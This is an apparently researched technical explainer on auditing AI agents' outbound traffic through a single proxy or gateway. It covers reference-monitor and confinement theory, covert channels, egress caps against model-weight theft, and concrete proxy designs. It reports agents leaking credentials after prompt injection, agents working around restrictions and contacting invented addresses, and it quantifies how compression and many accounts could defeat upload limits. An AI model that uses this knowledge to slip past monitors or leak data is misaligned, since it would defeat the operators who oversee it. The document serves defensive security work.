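# Auditing everything an AI agent sends out through a single chokepoint

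## What an outbound chokepoint is and why agents are given one

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a browser or an email account. An outbound chokepoint is the single point that everything the agent sends to the outside world must pass through, including web requests, emails and messages to other programs. Software at that point, or a person behind it, can check each item before letting it go and keep a record of it. Engineers call the outgoing traffic egress, and companies routed their employees' egress through central servers long before AI agents existed.

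Agents now work unattended for hours, writing and debugging code, managing email and shopping, according to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Anthropic tried supervising its coding agent, Claude Code, by asking users to approve each step. Users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention to each one as the requests piled up, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The company later let a second model approve some actions, but that model misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps. So Anthropic has put most of its effort into limiting what the agent can reach. A sandbox (a walled-off environment for running programs) that denied network access by default cut permission requests by 84%. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests security, also lists egress controls (limits on outbound network traffic) as mandatory for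 agents.

### How an agent reaches the outside

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. Some systems add sub-agents and more software to coordinate them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent runs. The model receives a goal, reasons over its context (all the text in front of it), picks a tool and its arguments, reads the result, and repeats until it decides the goal is met. Each result becomes part of the context, so anything a tool returns can influence the next choice. Because the model chooses tools as it runs, a reviewer cannot predict the agent's traffic by reading its code.

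Traffic leaves this loop by four main routes. Programs the agent runs open their own network connections. Tool calls, which are structured requests containing a tool's name and arguments, often go to tools on another machine; many agents connect to their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Agents may also send messages to other agents. Finally, the model itself usually runs on its provider's servers, so every turn of the loop sends the agent's context there, including code and documents, and the agent can't work if the operator blocks this connection. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns users that working on local files does not keep the model's processing on their own computer.

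### Forcing everything through one place

Two kinds of program do the checking. A proxy receives network requests and makes them on the sender's behalf, checking the connections and their addresses. A tool gateway sits between the agent and its tools. It checks the action and arguments in each tool call, then forwards and records the call. Both programs usually use default deny, which blocks any destination or action that isn't on a list of permitted ones, called an allowlist.

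To make all of an agent's traffic go through a proxy, the operator has to block every other route out. Anthropic notes in its deployment guide that most common programs obey a setting that directs their traffic to a proxy, but some ignore it and connect directly. An engineer writing for CNCF, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, blocked the other routes in a small test cluster. The web server NGINX acted as the proxy, firewall rules dropped all other outgoing traffic "so there is no second path", and every request left a record. An agent can also bypass a tool gateway, because a gateway "governs only the tools routed through it". *aiAuthZ* (2026) therefore puts the agent on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway.

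Many real arrangements fall short of this. GitHub's firewall for its coding agent covers only the programs the agent starts from its command line, not MCP servers or the steps that set up the environment. In *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress*, Imam (2026) explains that a tool list is not a network boundary, using the example of an agent that handles invoices and needs only two services. Its developer can list its tools exactly and still not know where it will connect, because a helper library may follow a link in a document.

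A chokepoint can span more than one machine. The agent in Podala Narasimha's design can reach a service that looks up addresses, the gateway, and a single model provider, so strictly speaking it has three exits. *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a system with one gateway for calls to models and another for calls to tools, and a single trace that links the records of both. In both designs, every route out is subject to the operator's rules. Security theory requires more of a reference monitor, which is a checker that sees every access, cannot be tampered with, and is small enough to verify.

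### One task, three requests

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a crash that a customer reported. The agent reads the report in the company's bug tracker, installs a software package it needs, looks up the error message with a search service, and posts its findings back to the tracker.

To install a package, the agent runs a program that connects to a package registry, a public library of software. The proxy checks the registry's name against the allowlist, where it will nearly always appear. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* offers a preset list of registries and code hosts for the company's cloud coding agent, and GitHub enables a similar list by default. If the agent tried to reach an unfamiliar server, the proxy could refuse. When GitHub's firewall blocks a connection, it attaches a warning to the agent's proposed code change, showing the blocked address and the command that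 tried to reach it. Because the connection to the registry is encrypted, an ordinary proxy can log the registry's name but not which package the agent downloaded or whether it was safe. Seeing more requires TLS interception, in which the proxy decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again for its destination.

A web search sends out whatever is in the query, and an error message pasted into it may include a customer's name or a password. A tool gateway receives the query as plain text and can check or block it, whereas a proxy that forwards the encrypted query can record only that the agent contacted the search service. If the search tool runs on the model provider's servers, even that contact is hidden, because the only traffic leaving the agent's environment is another call to the model. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security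 agencies from five countries warn that tools may act outside the boundary that the operator monitors. When OpenAI runs its coding agent internally, it allows web searches only from its own stored copies of pages (OpenAI, 2026). Search results are also worth checking, and Anthropic's proxies can inspect what a tool returns before it enters the model's context.

Posting to the bug tracker is the riskiest of these requests because it changes something that other people will read. The tracker must be on the allowlist for the agent to read the report, and Microsoft points out that access to a permitted service can allow writing as well as reading. Docker, whose software many developers use to isolate programs, warns that allowing a broad site such as a code host allows everything on it, including other users' content, and that agents could use the site to send data out. OpenAI offers a setting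 that allows only the types of web request normally used for reading, but here it would block the legitimate post along with any bad one. A tool gateway can be more selective. It receives a request to post specific text to a specific report, so it can inspect the text or hold the post for a person to approve. It can also add the tracker's password itself, so the agent never has it. These controls must be applied before the comment is posted, because stopping the agent afterwards does not take the comment down.

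### Blocking, detecting, reconstructing, attributing

Auditing an agent's traffic can mean any of four things, and a chokepoint that does one well can do another badly.

Blocking means refusing a request before it leaves, and it is separate from keeping records. In the Microsoft service that Imam describes, an operator can run a policy in Audit mode, which observes the agent's calls, or in Enforced mode, which stops the calls the policy forbids. If the invoice agent sends a payment file to an unknown address in Audit mode, the service records the call but lets the file go out.

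To stop a harmful action, a person or a monitor (a model or rule set that reads the agent's actions and flags harmful ones) must notice it while there is still time to intervene. Isolating the agent can make this harder. When Anthropic enclosed its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, in a virtual machine, it also shut out the security software that its business customers use to watch their computers. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. Some harmful requests also look ordinary. Anthropic writes that once a poisoned tool result has led an agent to send data out, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call."

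Reconstructing afterwards what an agent did requires detailed records. OpenAI's logs for its coding agent cover users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results and what the network proxy allowed or denied. OpenAI reasons that ordinary security logs record that a program started or a connection was attempted, but not why. But even a good record can go unread for a long time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an incident from January 2026 that the company found in stored transcripts only in August.

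Attribution means tying an action to a particular agent and to the person it was working for. Podala Narasimha lists untraceable actions as a threat in their own right. The six agencies explain that attribution is lost when agents share keys or have them stolen, when they hand work to sub-agents, and when logs are fragmented. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a purchasing agent's privileges, and the resulting log entries look legitimate because they carry a trusted agent's name. The agencies recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic identity. A chokepoint can make attribution easier or harder. If five coding agents post to the bug tracker through one gateway and one shared account, the tracker shows a single author. An auditor can then tell the agents apart only from the gateway's records, and only if the gateway made each agent identify itself.

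### Four threats

The simplest threat is an honest mistake. Podala Narasimha's list of adversaries includes "benign failure", in which the model gets something wrong without any adversary involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The coding agent might paste a log containing a customer's password into its comment. An allowlist would not stop this, because the agent would be using the right tool at the right destination. Only a check that reads the text might catch it. A limit on the number of requests would help with other mistakes, such as an agent stuck in a loop that keeps posting the same comment.

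Prompt injection hijacks an agent through instructions in text it reads. A model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and does not reliably tell them apart, so the customer's crash report could contain commands. OpenAI warns of a nearly identical case in its documentation. Models have become good at resisting these attacks. On one benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, though the figure rose to 5–6% when they could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went. Models are much worse at resisting when the instructions seem to come from the user. In an Anthropic exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and the agent sent credentials out in 24 of 25 runs. A network block stops data from going to a forbidden destination even if the model has been fooled, but it doesn't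 stop data from leaving through a permitted service. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Cowork, and now treats each allowlist entry as permission for everything the agent could do through that service.

An agent may also work around its limits to finish its task, even when nobody has hijacked it. NIST puts this in a separate category from attacks. A filter that looks for malicious instructions won't catch it, because there are none. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relays a case from August 2026 in which an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Anthropic has reported Claude getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The problem persists with better models, which in Anthropic's experience make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought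 to forbid. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that, after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR called concentrating on secure test environments alone a "losing battle".

The remaining threat is an outsider who attacks the chokepoint. In the strongest version of the *aiAuthZ* design, passwords and keys exist only on the gateway, so a tool that bypasses the gateway has none to use, but an intruder who breaks into it may get them all. Newly written software is a particular worry. Across Anthropic's products, the long-established isolation tools held up, but the allowlist proxy the company had built itself failed. The six agencies advise against relying on any single security mechanism, which is hard to follow in a design built around a single exit.

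A single exit gives the people overseeing an agent one place to set rules, watch traffic and keep records, and it closes routes that nobody was watching. But it also puts those rules and records, and often the agent's passwords, in one place, where a single flaw can expose them all. This makes it an obvious target for an attacker or a determined agent. Whether the benefits outweigh the risks is an open question, and the answer may depend on the threat.

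## What security theory says one checkpoint can guarantee

The argument for a single checkpoint dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. It asked a panel of specialists how to stop a malicious user from writing a program that took over the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) gave the panel's answer, a reference monitor that checks whether a program's user has permission each time the program tries to use a file, a device or another program. The monitor looks up permissions in a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the allowed actions in the cells. An agent's allowlist amounts to one row of this table.

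Anderson set three requirements for the monitor: nobody can tamper with it, every access goes through it, and it is small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Anderson argued that without this complete analysis, nobody has grounds to certify the system as secure. Hiring a team to attack the system is no substitute, because a failed attack leaves its security unknown. In 1972, every such team that the panel knew of had got in, so this problem was still hypothetical.

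If designers let some programs skip the check, Anderson counts those programs as part of the security mechanism, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The study applies this rule to a Honeywell computer of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory, but the check was off during most of the operating system's work for users. The operating system therefore counted as part of that mechanism, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large for anyone to analyze completely. Attackers had also broken into it repeatedly, so it failed all three requirements.

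Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* built on this thinking with eight design principles. "Complete mediation" means checking every access to every object. It requires a foolproof way to identify who is making each request, and suspicion of any shortcut that reuses an earlier decision. "Economy of mechanism" means keeping the design small and simple, because flaws that open unwanted paths go unnoticed in normal use and engineers have to find them by inspecting the software line by line. They also argued for default deny, because a mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate and users complain, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through unnoticed.

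Another of the eight principles, "least common mechanism", is to share as little machinery as possible between users, because anything they share could carry information from one to another, and a flaw in it could harm them all. A gateway that serves every agent in a company is shared in this way. Saltzer and Schroeder, who made a classic case for checking everything, therefore also warned against having everyone depend on the same checker. They offered no formula for weighing one principle against another, and described the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

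### Testing an agent proxy

With the other routes blocked, an agent proxy can monitor nearly every network connection, but the exceptions matter. By Anderson's rule, the MCP servers that GitHub's firewall doesn't cover are part of the security mechanism, and the operator has to trust them as much as the firewall. The same is true of a model provider whose servers run web searches for the agent. The guarantee also depends on what counts as an access. Without TLS interception, a proxy that forwards an encrypted connection checks it only when it opens, then passes along whatever the agent sends. It is therefore relying on the kind of remembered decision that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted.

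Protecting the proxy from tampering is easier than it was on the Honeywell machine, because the operator can run the proxy on a separate computer where the agent has no account. But the proxy still has to read what the agent sends, and whoever controls the agent controls that input. If the proxy uses a language model to check the input, the input may contain instructions aimed at that model.

The guarantee also depends on how much the agent can do. Anderson thought that even the insecure computers of 1972 could support a safe system for looking up records, as long as users could only submit queries, not write programs. An agent with a few narrowly defined tools is in roughly the same position as those users. An agent with a command line can write and run any program, which is the case the panel thought no commercial system could handle.

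The hardest requirement to meet is that the checkpoint be small enough to analyze completely. A proxy that understands web protocols, encryption and tool formats is a large program, and nobody can completely analyze a model with billions of parameters. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by proposing an operating system for agents that divides the work among three parts. A small kernel isolates the agents from one another and schedules their computing time. A second layer decides whether each request fits the task that the agent declared when it started. If it does, a gateway, which is the agent's only way out, carries out the request, handling the complicated protocols and holding the passwords. Engineers could plausibly verify the kernel, but the gateway is still complicated, and a flaw in it could expose the passwords even if the kernel is sound.

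Anderson also listed the assumptions behind a reference monitor: reliable identification of every user, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. The first assumption does not hold when agents share an account.

### The confinement problem

Even a perfect reference monitor would guarantee only that the agent contacts permitted places in permitted ways. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked for a stronger guarantee, that a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure it passed none of that data back to the program's owner. The customer can see wrong results if the program does its job badly, but there is usually no sign of a leak. An operator whose agent reads confidential files is in the customer's position, and an attacker who has hijacked the agent is in the program owner's.

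A program that never calls another program can't leak, but Lampson dismissed such total isolation as impractical, and an agent cut off from its tools and its model would be useless. Lampson's next rule lets a confined program call other programs if each of them is either trusted or also confined. This is a severe condition for an agent because the operator can't confine a bug tracker or a search service that another company runs. Allowing the agent to use such a service means trusting it and everything it might do on the agent's behalf. Wherever that trust is misplaced, there is an indirect path to the outside through a permitted service, and the chokepoint can't observe the last step because it happens on someone else's computer.

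Lampson sorted leaks into three kinds. A program can store data where someone else will later read it. It can use a legitimate output, such as the bill its owner has to receive. Or it can use a covert channel, something never meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on the computer's speed. Restricting the format of the bill cuts the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it takes much stronger measures. The same is true of any comment, query or page request an agent needs to send. A covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, according to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, so it is not necessarily a bug that a careful engineer could fix.

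To close these channels completely, the customer would have to determine everything that goes into them, and the system would have to enforce those choices, slowing the program down if necessary. An operator could do this by fixing the destination, wording and timing of every request in advance. The agent would then have no choices left to signal with, but it would also be little more than a script. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson offers a less demanding alternative, which is to limit how much the channels can carry. Zhao and colleagues' gateway does this by padding messages and controlling how fast they leave.

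### What a checker can learn from one run

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a checkpoint can enforce. The analysis covers any mechanism that watches a program's steps as they happen and stops the program when its next step would break a rule. Such mechanisms include reference monitors, firewalls, and proxies that block an agent's requests.

Write σ for one run of the program and P(σ) for the statement that the run obeys the rule. Schneider showed that such a mechanism can enforce the rule only if it meets these conditions:

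- The program complies exactly when P(σ) is true of each of its possible runs, taken separately.
- If P is false of a partial run, it is false of every continuation of that run.
- If P(σ) is false, it is already false of some finite opening portion of σ.

Computer scientists call a rule a safety property if a mechanism can judge each run without knowing about other runs, every violation happens at a definite step, and nothing later can undo a violation. Two examples are "never contact a server that isn't on the allowlist" and "never send more than 1 GB in a day".

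A checkpoint cannot determine from a single run whether an agent has obeyed the rule "never reveal anything about this key." Suppose the agent sends an ordinary request to a permitted site. Whether the request reveals anything about the key depends on whether the agent would have sent a different one if the key had been different, and the record of one run doesn't show that. An operator could run the agent again with another key and compare the results, but the comparison would be hard to interpret because language models often respond differently to the same input.

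A single checkpoint can't enforce some safety properties either. A proxy can detect that an agent has missed a reporting deadline, but it can't make the agent report. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's result by separating the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. They also describe work on monitors that insert or suppress actions, as a gateway does when it strips a password from a message. These monitors can enforce more rules, but the difficulty with the key remains because they still observe only one run.

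A checkpoint can enforce a stricter rule that makes the leak impossible. Schneider's example forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. This also blocks every harmless message after that point, so a coding agent that had read a customer's crash report could never post its findings. Zhao and colleagues propose a milder version, in which the system labels data by its source. When labeled data is about to leave, the system blocks it, redacts it or asks a person. With a language model, the labels would tend to spread. Anything the model writes after reading a confidential document might depend on that document, so a cautious system would soon be labeling everything.

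Schneider showed that mechanisms used in tandem enforce all of their rules, so operators can add a tool gateway behind a proxy without weakening what the proxy enforces.

### How many bits can get out

If a sender can choose among k options that the recipient can tell apart, each choice carries at most log₂(k) bits. An agent with 64 permitted destinations can therefore convey up to log₂(64) = 6 bits with each request, even if the proxy fixes everything else about the request. At that rate, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes at least 43 requests (256 ÷ 6 ≈ 42.7). Cutting the allowlist from 64 destinations to 8 lowers the limit to 3 bits per request, which only doubles the minimum to 86 requests, because capacity grows with the logarithm of the number of choices.

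These are upper limits because they assume the recipient can see which destination the agent chose. Someone who controls only one of the 64 sites would learn less. Real requests also carry content, which usually matters far more than the destination. One kilobyte of free text holds 8,000 bits, enough for 31 such keys, so an operator who lets agents write free text to outside services has little reason to worry about the 6 bits carried by the choice of destination.

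An agent that made 1,000 requests a day at 6 bits each could leak 750 bytes a day, or 23 keys. At that rate, leaking 1 TB of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would take more than three million years. A limit that makes stealing a model impractical can therefore do almost nothing to protect a password. The dependable way to protect a password is to keep the agent from ever reading it, as the *aiAuthZ* design does. That isn't possible for customer records the agent needs to read for its work.

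### Capping the volume

For large secrets, an operator can cap the total amount of data that leaves in a day. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, suggested this for model weights because they are enormous files, unlike the emails or source code that defenders usually protect. At a cap of 1 GB a day, stealing 1 TB of weights takes 1,000 days. The cap works even if the operator can't recognize the data or doesn't know how the thief got in. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, point out that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB of data. But a cap of 1 GB a day does little to protect small secrets. It would let out 31 million encryption keys in a day, and a list of 10,000 customers, at 100 bytes each, would use a thousandth of the day's allowance.

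Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, as part of the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards introduced with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the computing environments that hold model weights, and treats them as more experimental than the company's other new measures. Security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*. The company did not disclose the limits, but expected them to become low enough over time that even a thief who had compromised much of its systems would struggle to finish before someone noticed. Setting the limits had already forced the company to work out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect intrusions. The ASL-3 standard does not cover nation-state attackers or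 sophisticated insiders, who may be the most able to carry out a slow theft.

A thief can also make the file smaller before sending it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that weights can shrink by a factor of 16 to 100 if the thief is willing to spend computing power on restoring the model afterwards. They calculate the length of a theft in days as

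T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the data sent to each user per day, N is the number of accounts that the thief controls, and s is the share of that traffic in which the thief can hide stolen data. If the defender has the same chance p of noticing the theft each day, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^T. The table applies this to 1 TB of weights under a cap of 1 GB a day, generously assuming that the thief can use the whole allowance.

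| Compression | Days needed | Finishes unnoticed if p = 0.1% | Finishes unnoticed if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 16-fold | 62.5 | 94% | 53% |
| 100-fold | 10 | 99% | 90% |

Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detecting a theft each day. At that rate, even a theft lasting almost three years succeeds more than a third of the time. A cap on outgoing data gives defenders more time to detect a theft, but they need monitoring good enough to use that time.

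The 100-fold figure is much less certain than the 16-fold one. The team compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to a little over one bit per parameter, and after repair its score on a broad multiple-choice exam fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with 7 billion parameters, which got far less repair, dropped from 70.5% to 61.2% under milder compression and to 48.5% at 1.5 bits per parameter. The most extreme ratio, 160-fold, comes from measuring how closely a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals, and nobody fully tested whether that model still worked. The experiments suggest that larger models are easier to compress, which would favor the thief.

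Defenders can also use compression, to lower the cap on outgoing data. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* explains that the main obstacle to a tight cap is the amount of data customers need. Text generally compresses better than weights do. Standard software shrinks it to about a third of its size, and methods that use a language model can reach about a tenth. A provider whose customers receive 10 GB of text a day could, in principle, set the cap at 1 GB. To decompress text compressed with a language model, the recipient needs a copy of the same model, and small numerical differences between computers can make the text impossible to recover.

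Rinberg and colleagues also tested a more drastic arrangement, in which a weaker model writes the response and a strong model only answers its yes-or-no questions. With ten answers, the weaker model solved between 7% and 72% of the problems it had first failed but a stronger model could solve, depending on the benchmark. On the easier benchmarks it did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so rethinking the problem accounted for much of the improvement there. The researchers warn that a thief could use the same techniques to get more out of every bit, which makes a small leak more valuable.

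Sharing a cap among many users weakens it. Brown and colleagues imagine a service that sends ten pages of text a day to each of 100 million users, or about 3 TB in total. The model in their example takes up 3.6 TB, so a thief who could use the whole of a cap high enough for those users could extract the model in little more than a day. They assume the thief controls only 0.2% of the accounts and can hide data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. The theft then takes 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If each user also receives one image a day, it takes 118 days without compression and less than four with it.

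Commenters on Greenblatt's post raised the same problem. One calculated that leaking 128 bytes in each of 10 million sessions a month would take more than 40 years to release a 0.64 TB model, but that a billion sessions a month would take under half a year. Someone acknowledged in reply that the method only makes sense if the total outflow is similar in size to the weights. Other controls can reduce the share of the cap that a thief can use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends fixed message formats, identity checks on users, and a rule that every message leaving the server must answer one that came in.

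A company running its own agents faces a smaller version of the sharing problem. If 50 agents share 1 GB a day, a hijacked agent can use whatever the other 49 leave over, and an agent stuck in a loop can use up the allowance and stop the rest from working. Giving each agent its own 20 MB prevents both, as long as the gateway can tell the agents apart. The cap also has to cover all exits together. Three exits capped separately at 1 GB can let out 3 GB a day unless the operator adds up their traffic, a step that a single exit makes unnecessary.

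## How network proxies for agents work

A proxy can enforce an allowlist or a cap on outgoing data only if the network forces all traffic through it. In *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, the blogger simedw explains how the AI company V7 makes its proxy the only way out, starting with two simpler designs that leave other routes open.

### Closing the other routes

The simplest design only puts the proxy's address in environment variables, which are standard settings that many programs read. Some programs ignore these variables, and the agent could change them or write a short program that opens its own connection. V7 still sets them to help ordinary tools find the proxy, but according to simedw they "play no role in security".

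The operator has to enforce the restriction below the application layer, in the parts of the operating system and network that carry data for every program. The agent also has to run in an isolated environment, such as a container or virtual machine, without permission to change those parts. INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network*, which describes a developer's setup of this kind on a Mac, warns that an agent able to edit the firewall rules could give itself open network access.

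V7's second design puts the agent on an internal network with no route to the internet, and connects the proxy to both that network and an outside one. This leaves some smaller gaps. The agent can still look up website addresses, and each lookup sends a little text outside. It may also be able to reach other services on the computer that hosts it. Traffic over IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, needs its own firewall rules.

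The production version adds a firewall that lets the agent connect only to the proxy's address and port, and drops and logs all other connection attempts. It also limits each agent's connections and bandwidth, so one runaway agent can't use up the whole link. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, gets a similar result by giving each sandbox a private network that leads only to the proxy. A program that ignores the proxy settings then has no other route out of the sandbox, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*. Docker sends all of a sandbox's TCP connections, the kind that web traffic normally uses, through a proxy on the user's computer and blocks other protocols by default.

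### From a name to a decision

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a website's name into the numeric address a program needs to connect to it. V7 turns off DNS lookups inside the sandbox and has the proxy do them. This closes a covert channel, since lookups can carry data out. It also lets the proxy control where a name leads, which matters because a permitted name can point to a forbidden address, such as an internal server or the service that issues temporary credentials to programs on a cloud computer. V7's proxy refuses names that lead to private addresses. For other names, it connects to the exact address it checked, so nobody can substitute another one between the check and the connection.

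Other designs are less strict about DNS. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also checks which address a hostname resolves to but doesn't force the connection to use that address. This reduces the risk that a different address is substituted after the check but doesn't eliminate it, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI advises users who expect hostile DNS to add controls at a lower level. INNOQ's developer left DNS open and planned to restrict it later.

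The proxy also has to identify which agent sent each request. V7 gives each run a short-lived token that identifies the customer and the run's permissions. The agent can read the token, so V7 relies on the token's short lifetime to limit misuse. The proxy verifies the token, finds the allowlist for that run and checks whether the requested host is on it.

With default deny, the proxy refuses any host that isn't on its allowlist. This suits agents because nobody can predict every wrong address they might try. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* collects reports of agents contacting invented addresses on Alibaba's cloud while running Alibaba's freely downloadable Qwen3.8 models. During a test at the AI company Cohere, one of these models tried to upload a test string to such an address but failed because the sandbox had no route out. A developer on another project logged 11 requests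 to invented addresses from an unidentified model. Those requests went out, and one carried a fragment of a file the agent was working on. Someone has published a plugin just to block the Alibaba addresses, but a list of known bad addresses can't block new ones that a model invents.

If the host is on the list, the proxy opens the connection and passes the data along. If it isn't, the proxy can refuse the connection or ask a person to approve it. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's policy for its own staff's use of Codex, which allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. In OpenShell, an approved address stays on the list until someone destroys the sandbox or changes its rules, so a hurried approval can widen the agent's access long after the request that prompted it.

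Finally, the proxy records its decision. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell logs each blocked connection's destination and port, the program that tried to connect, and the reason for the refusal. Operators can use these records to correct the allowlist. INNOQ's developer added sites as the log showed that legitimate work needed them, and ended up with 12 entries that rarely change.

### What the proxy can read

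When a program visits an encrypted site through a proxy, it first asks the proxy for a connection to a named host. The program and the site then agree on encryption keys, and the proxy passes along data that it can't read.

With TLS interception, the proxy answers in place of the site. It presents a certificate (the digital document used to verify a site's identity) that it generates on the spot for that host. The program accepts the certificate because the operator has set up the agent's environment to trust certificates that the proxy issues. The proxy then opens a second encrypted connection to the real site and can read or change the data it passes between the program and the site.

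| | Without TLS interception | With TLS interception |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Host and port | Also the exact page or function |
| Type of request | Hidden | The method, such as GET to read or POST to send |
| Contents | Hidden, apart from the amount of data | Readable in both directions |
| Timing | When the connection opens, closes and carries data | Also when each request starts and ends |
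| Example of a rule | "Allow this code host" | "Allow reading this repository" |
| Adding a key to a request | Impossible | Possible |

Without interception, an operator can't enforce a rule that lets an agent read from a site but not write to it. Codex's local proxy has a read-only mode like the one OpenAI offers in the cloud, but Vaughan (2026) points out in *Codex CLI Network Proxy* that encryption hides the HTTP method from the proxy unless the operator also turns on interception. V7 decrypts traffic so that it can, for example, block writes to private code repositories while allowing reads from public ones. It also uses the decrypted traffic to measure each customer's model usage.

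Decrypting traffic and inspecting its contents are separate steps. OpenShell decrypts most encrypted connections by default, but it inspects individual requests only for hosts where the operator has turned this on. For other hosts, it checks only the host, port and program before letting traffic through.

Interception takes work to set up and can create security risks. Programs written in different languages look for trusted certificates in different places, and simedw lists five settings that the operator has to get right. If one is missing, some program will report an error, and the agent may respond by turning off certificate checks. That wouldn't let it out of the sandbox, but the same shortcut could end up in code it writes for customers. Some programs accept only the site's real certificate and won't work with interception. INNOQ's developer avoided interception partly to escape this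 work, and so couldn't see what the agent sent. Interception also makes the proxy a more attractive target for attackers, because it handles private data in readable form. Field studies found that many older interception products weakened the encryption they replaced.

### Keys the agent never holds

An agent can't leak a password or key it never holds. V7 gives the agent a meaningless placeholder, and the proxy swaps in the real credential as the request leaves.

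Several products now let a proxy add secret keys to an agent's outgoing requests. Claude Code's sandbox can hide a key from the commands Claude runs and have the proxy insert it on the way out, but only for keys the user lists, according to Anthropic's *Settings reference*. This normally requires TLS interception, because the proxy has to change the contents of an encrypted message. In Claude Code's cloud version, a proxy outside the agent's virtual machine adds the key, according to Anthropic's *Cloud environments*. Storing a key there also lets the agent reach most hosts the key is for, even if the network settings would otherwise block them.

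The proxy can also choose a different key for each agent. Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic* gives code for looking up a key by the sandbox's identity. An outside service could then tell apart agents that would otherwise share one account, as long as it records which key each request used. Cloudflare's documentation also describes how an operator can give a sandbox access to a code host during setup and withdraw it afterwards. Similarly, the cloud version of OpenAI's Codex makes secrets available while a setup script installs software, then removes them before the agent starts work.

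A hijacked agent can still use a key that it can't read, because the proxy attaches the key to any request its rules permit. If the key allows deletion and the rules don't forbid it, the agent can delete things. The operator needs keys with narrow permissions, or rules about what the agent may do with them. For example, Anthropic's cloud sessions use a separate proxy for GitHub that restricts most requests to the repositories attached to the session and blocks the deletion of branches (parallel versions of the code). But it doesn't limit which branches the agent can update, so a team that wants to protect its main version has to set that rule on GitHub.

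### Five documented designs

Operators often leave settings as they find them, so a product's defaults matter as much as the controls it offers.

| Design | Default | How fine the rules are | What it logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's local sandbox | Off. Once on, it asks about, refuses or allows each new host, depending on the permission mode | Host and port | Blocked attempts |
| OpenAI Codex, local version | No network access for commands | Host, with an optional read-only mode | Approvals, tool results and other events, once someone turns logging on |
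| NVIDIA OpenShell | Blocks every host that isn't on the allowlist | Host, port and program, and optionally method and path | Blocked connections, and requests that break the finer rules |
| Microsoft Foundry (preview) | The operator attaches a policy in Audit or Enforced mode | Host | The agent's calls, in Audit mode |
| NGINX and OpenTelemetry (test setup) | Blocks every host that isn't on the allowlist | Host | One trace record per request |

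Several of Claude Code's defaults favor keeping the agent working. If its sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it, unless the user or the company has changed a setting. Claude can also ask to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, and the permission mode determines who approves the retry. A company can forbid both. Even then, the sandbox covers only the commands Claude runs, while Claude's built-in web tool follows separate permission rules. Anyone who wants a log of every request can substitute their own proxy, but Claude Code then stops applying its own host rules to traffic sent there. If the new proxy has no allowlist, the agent has fewer restrictions than before.

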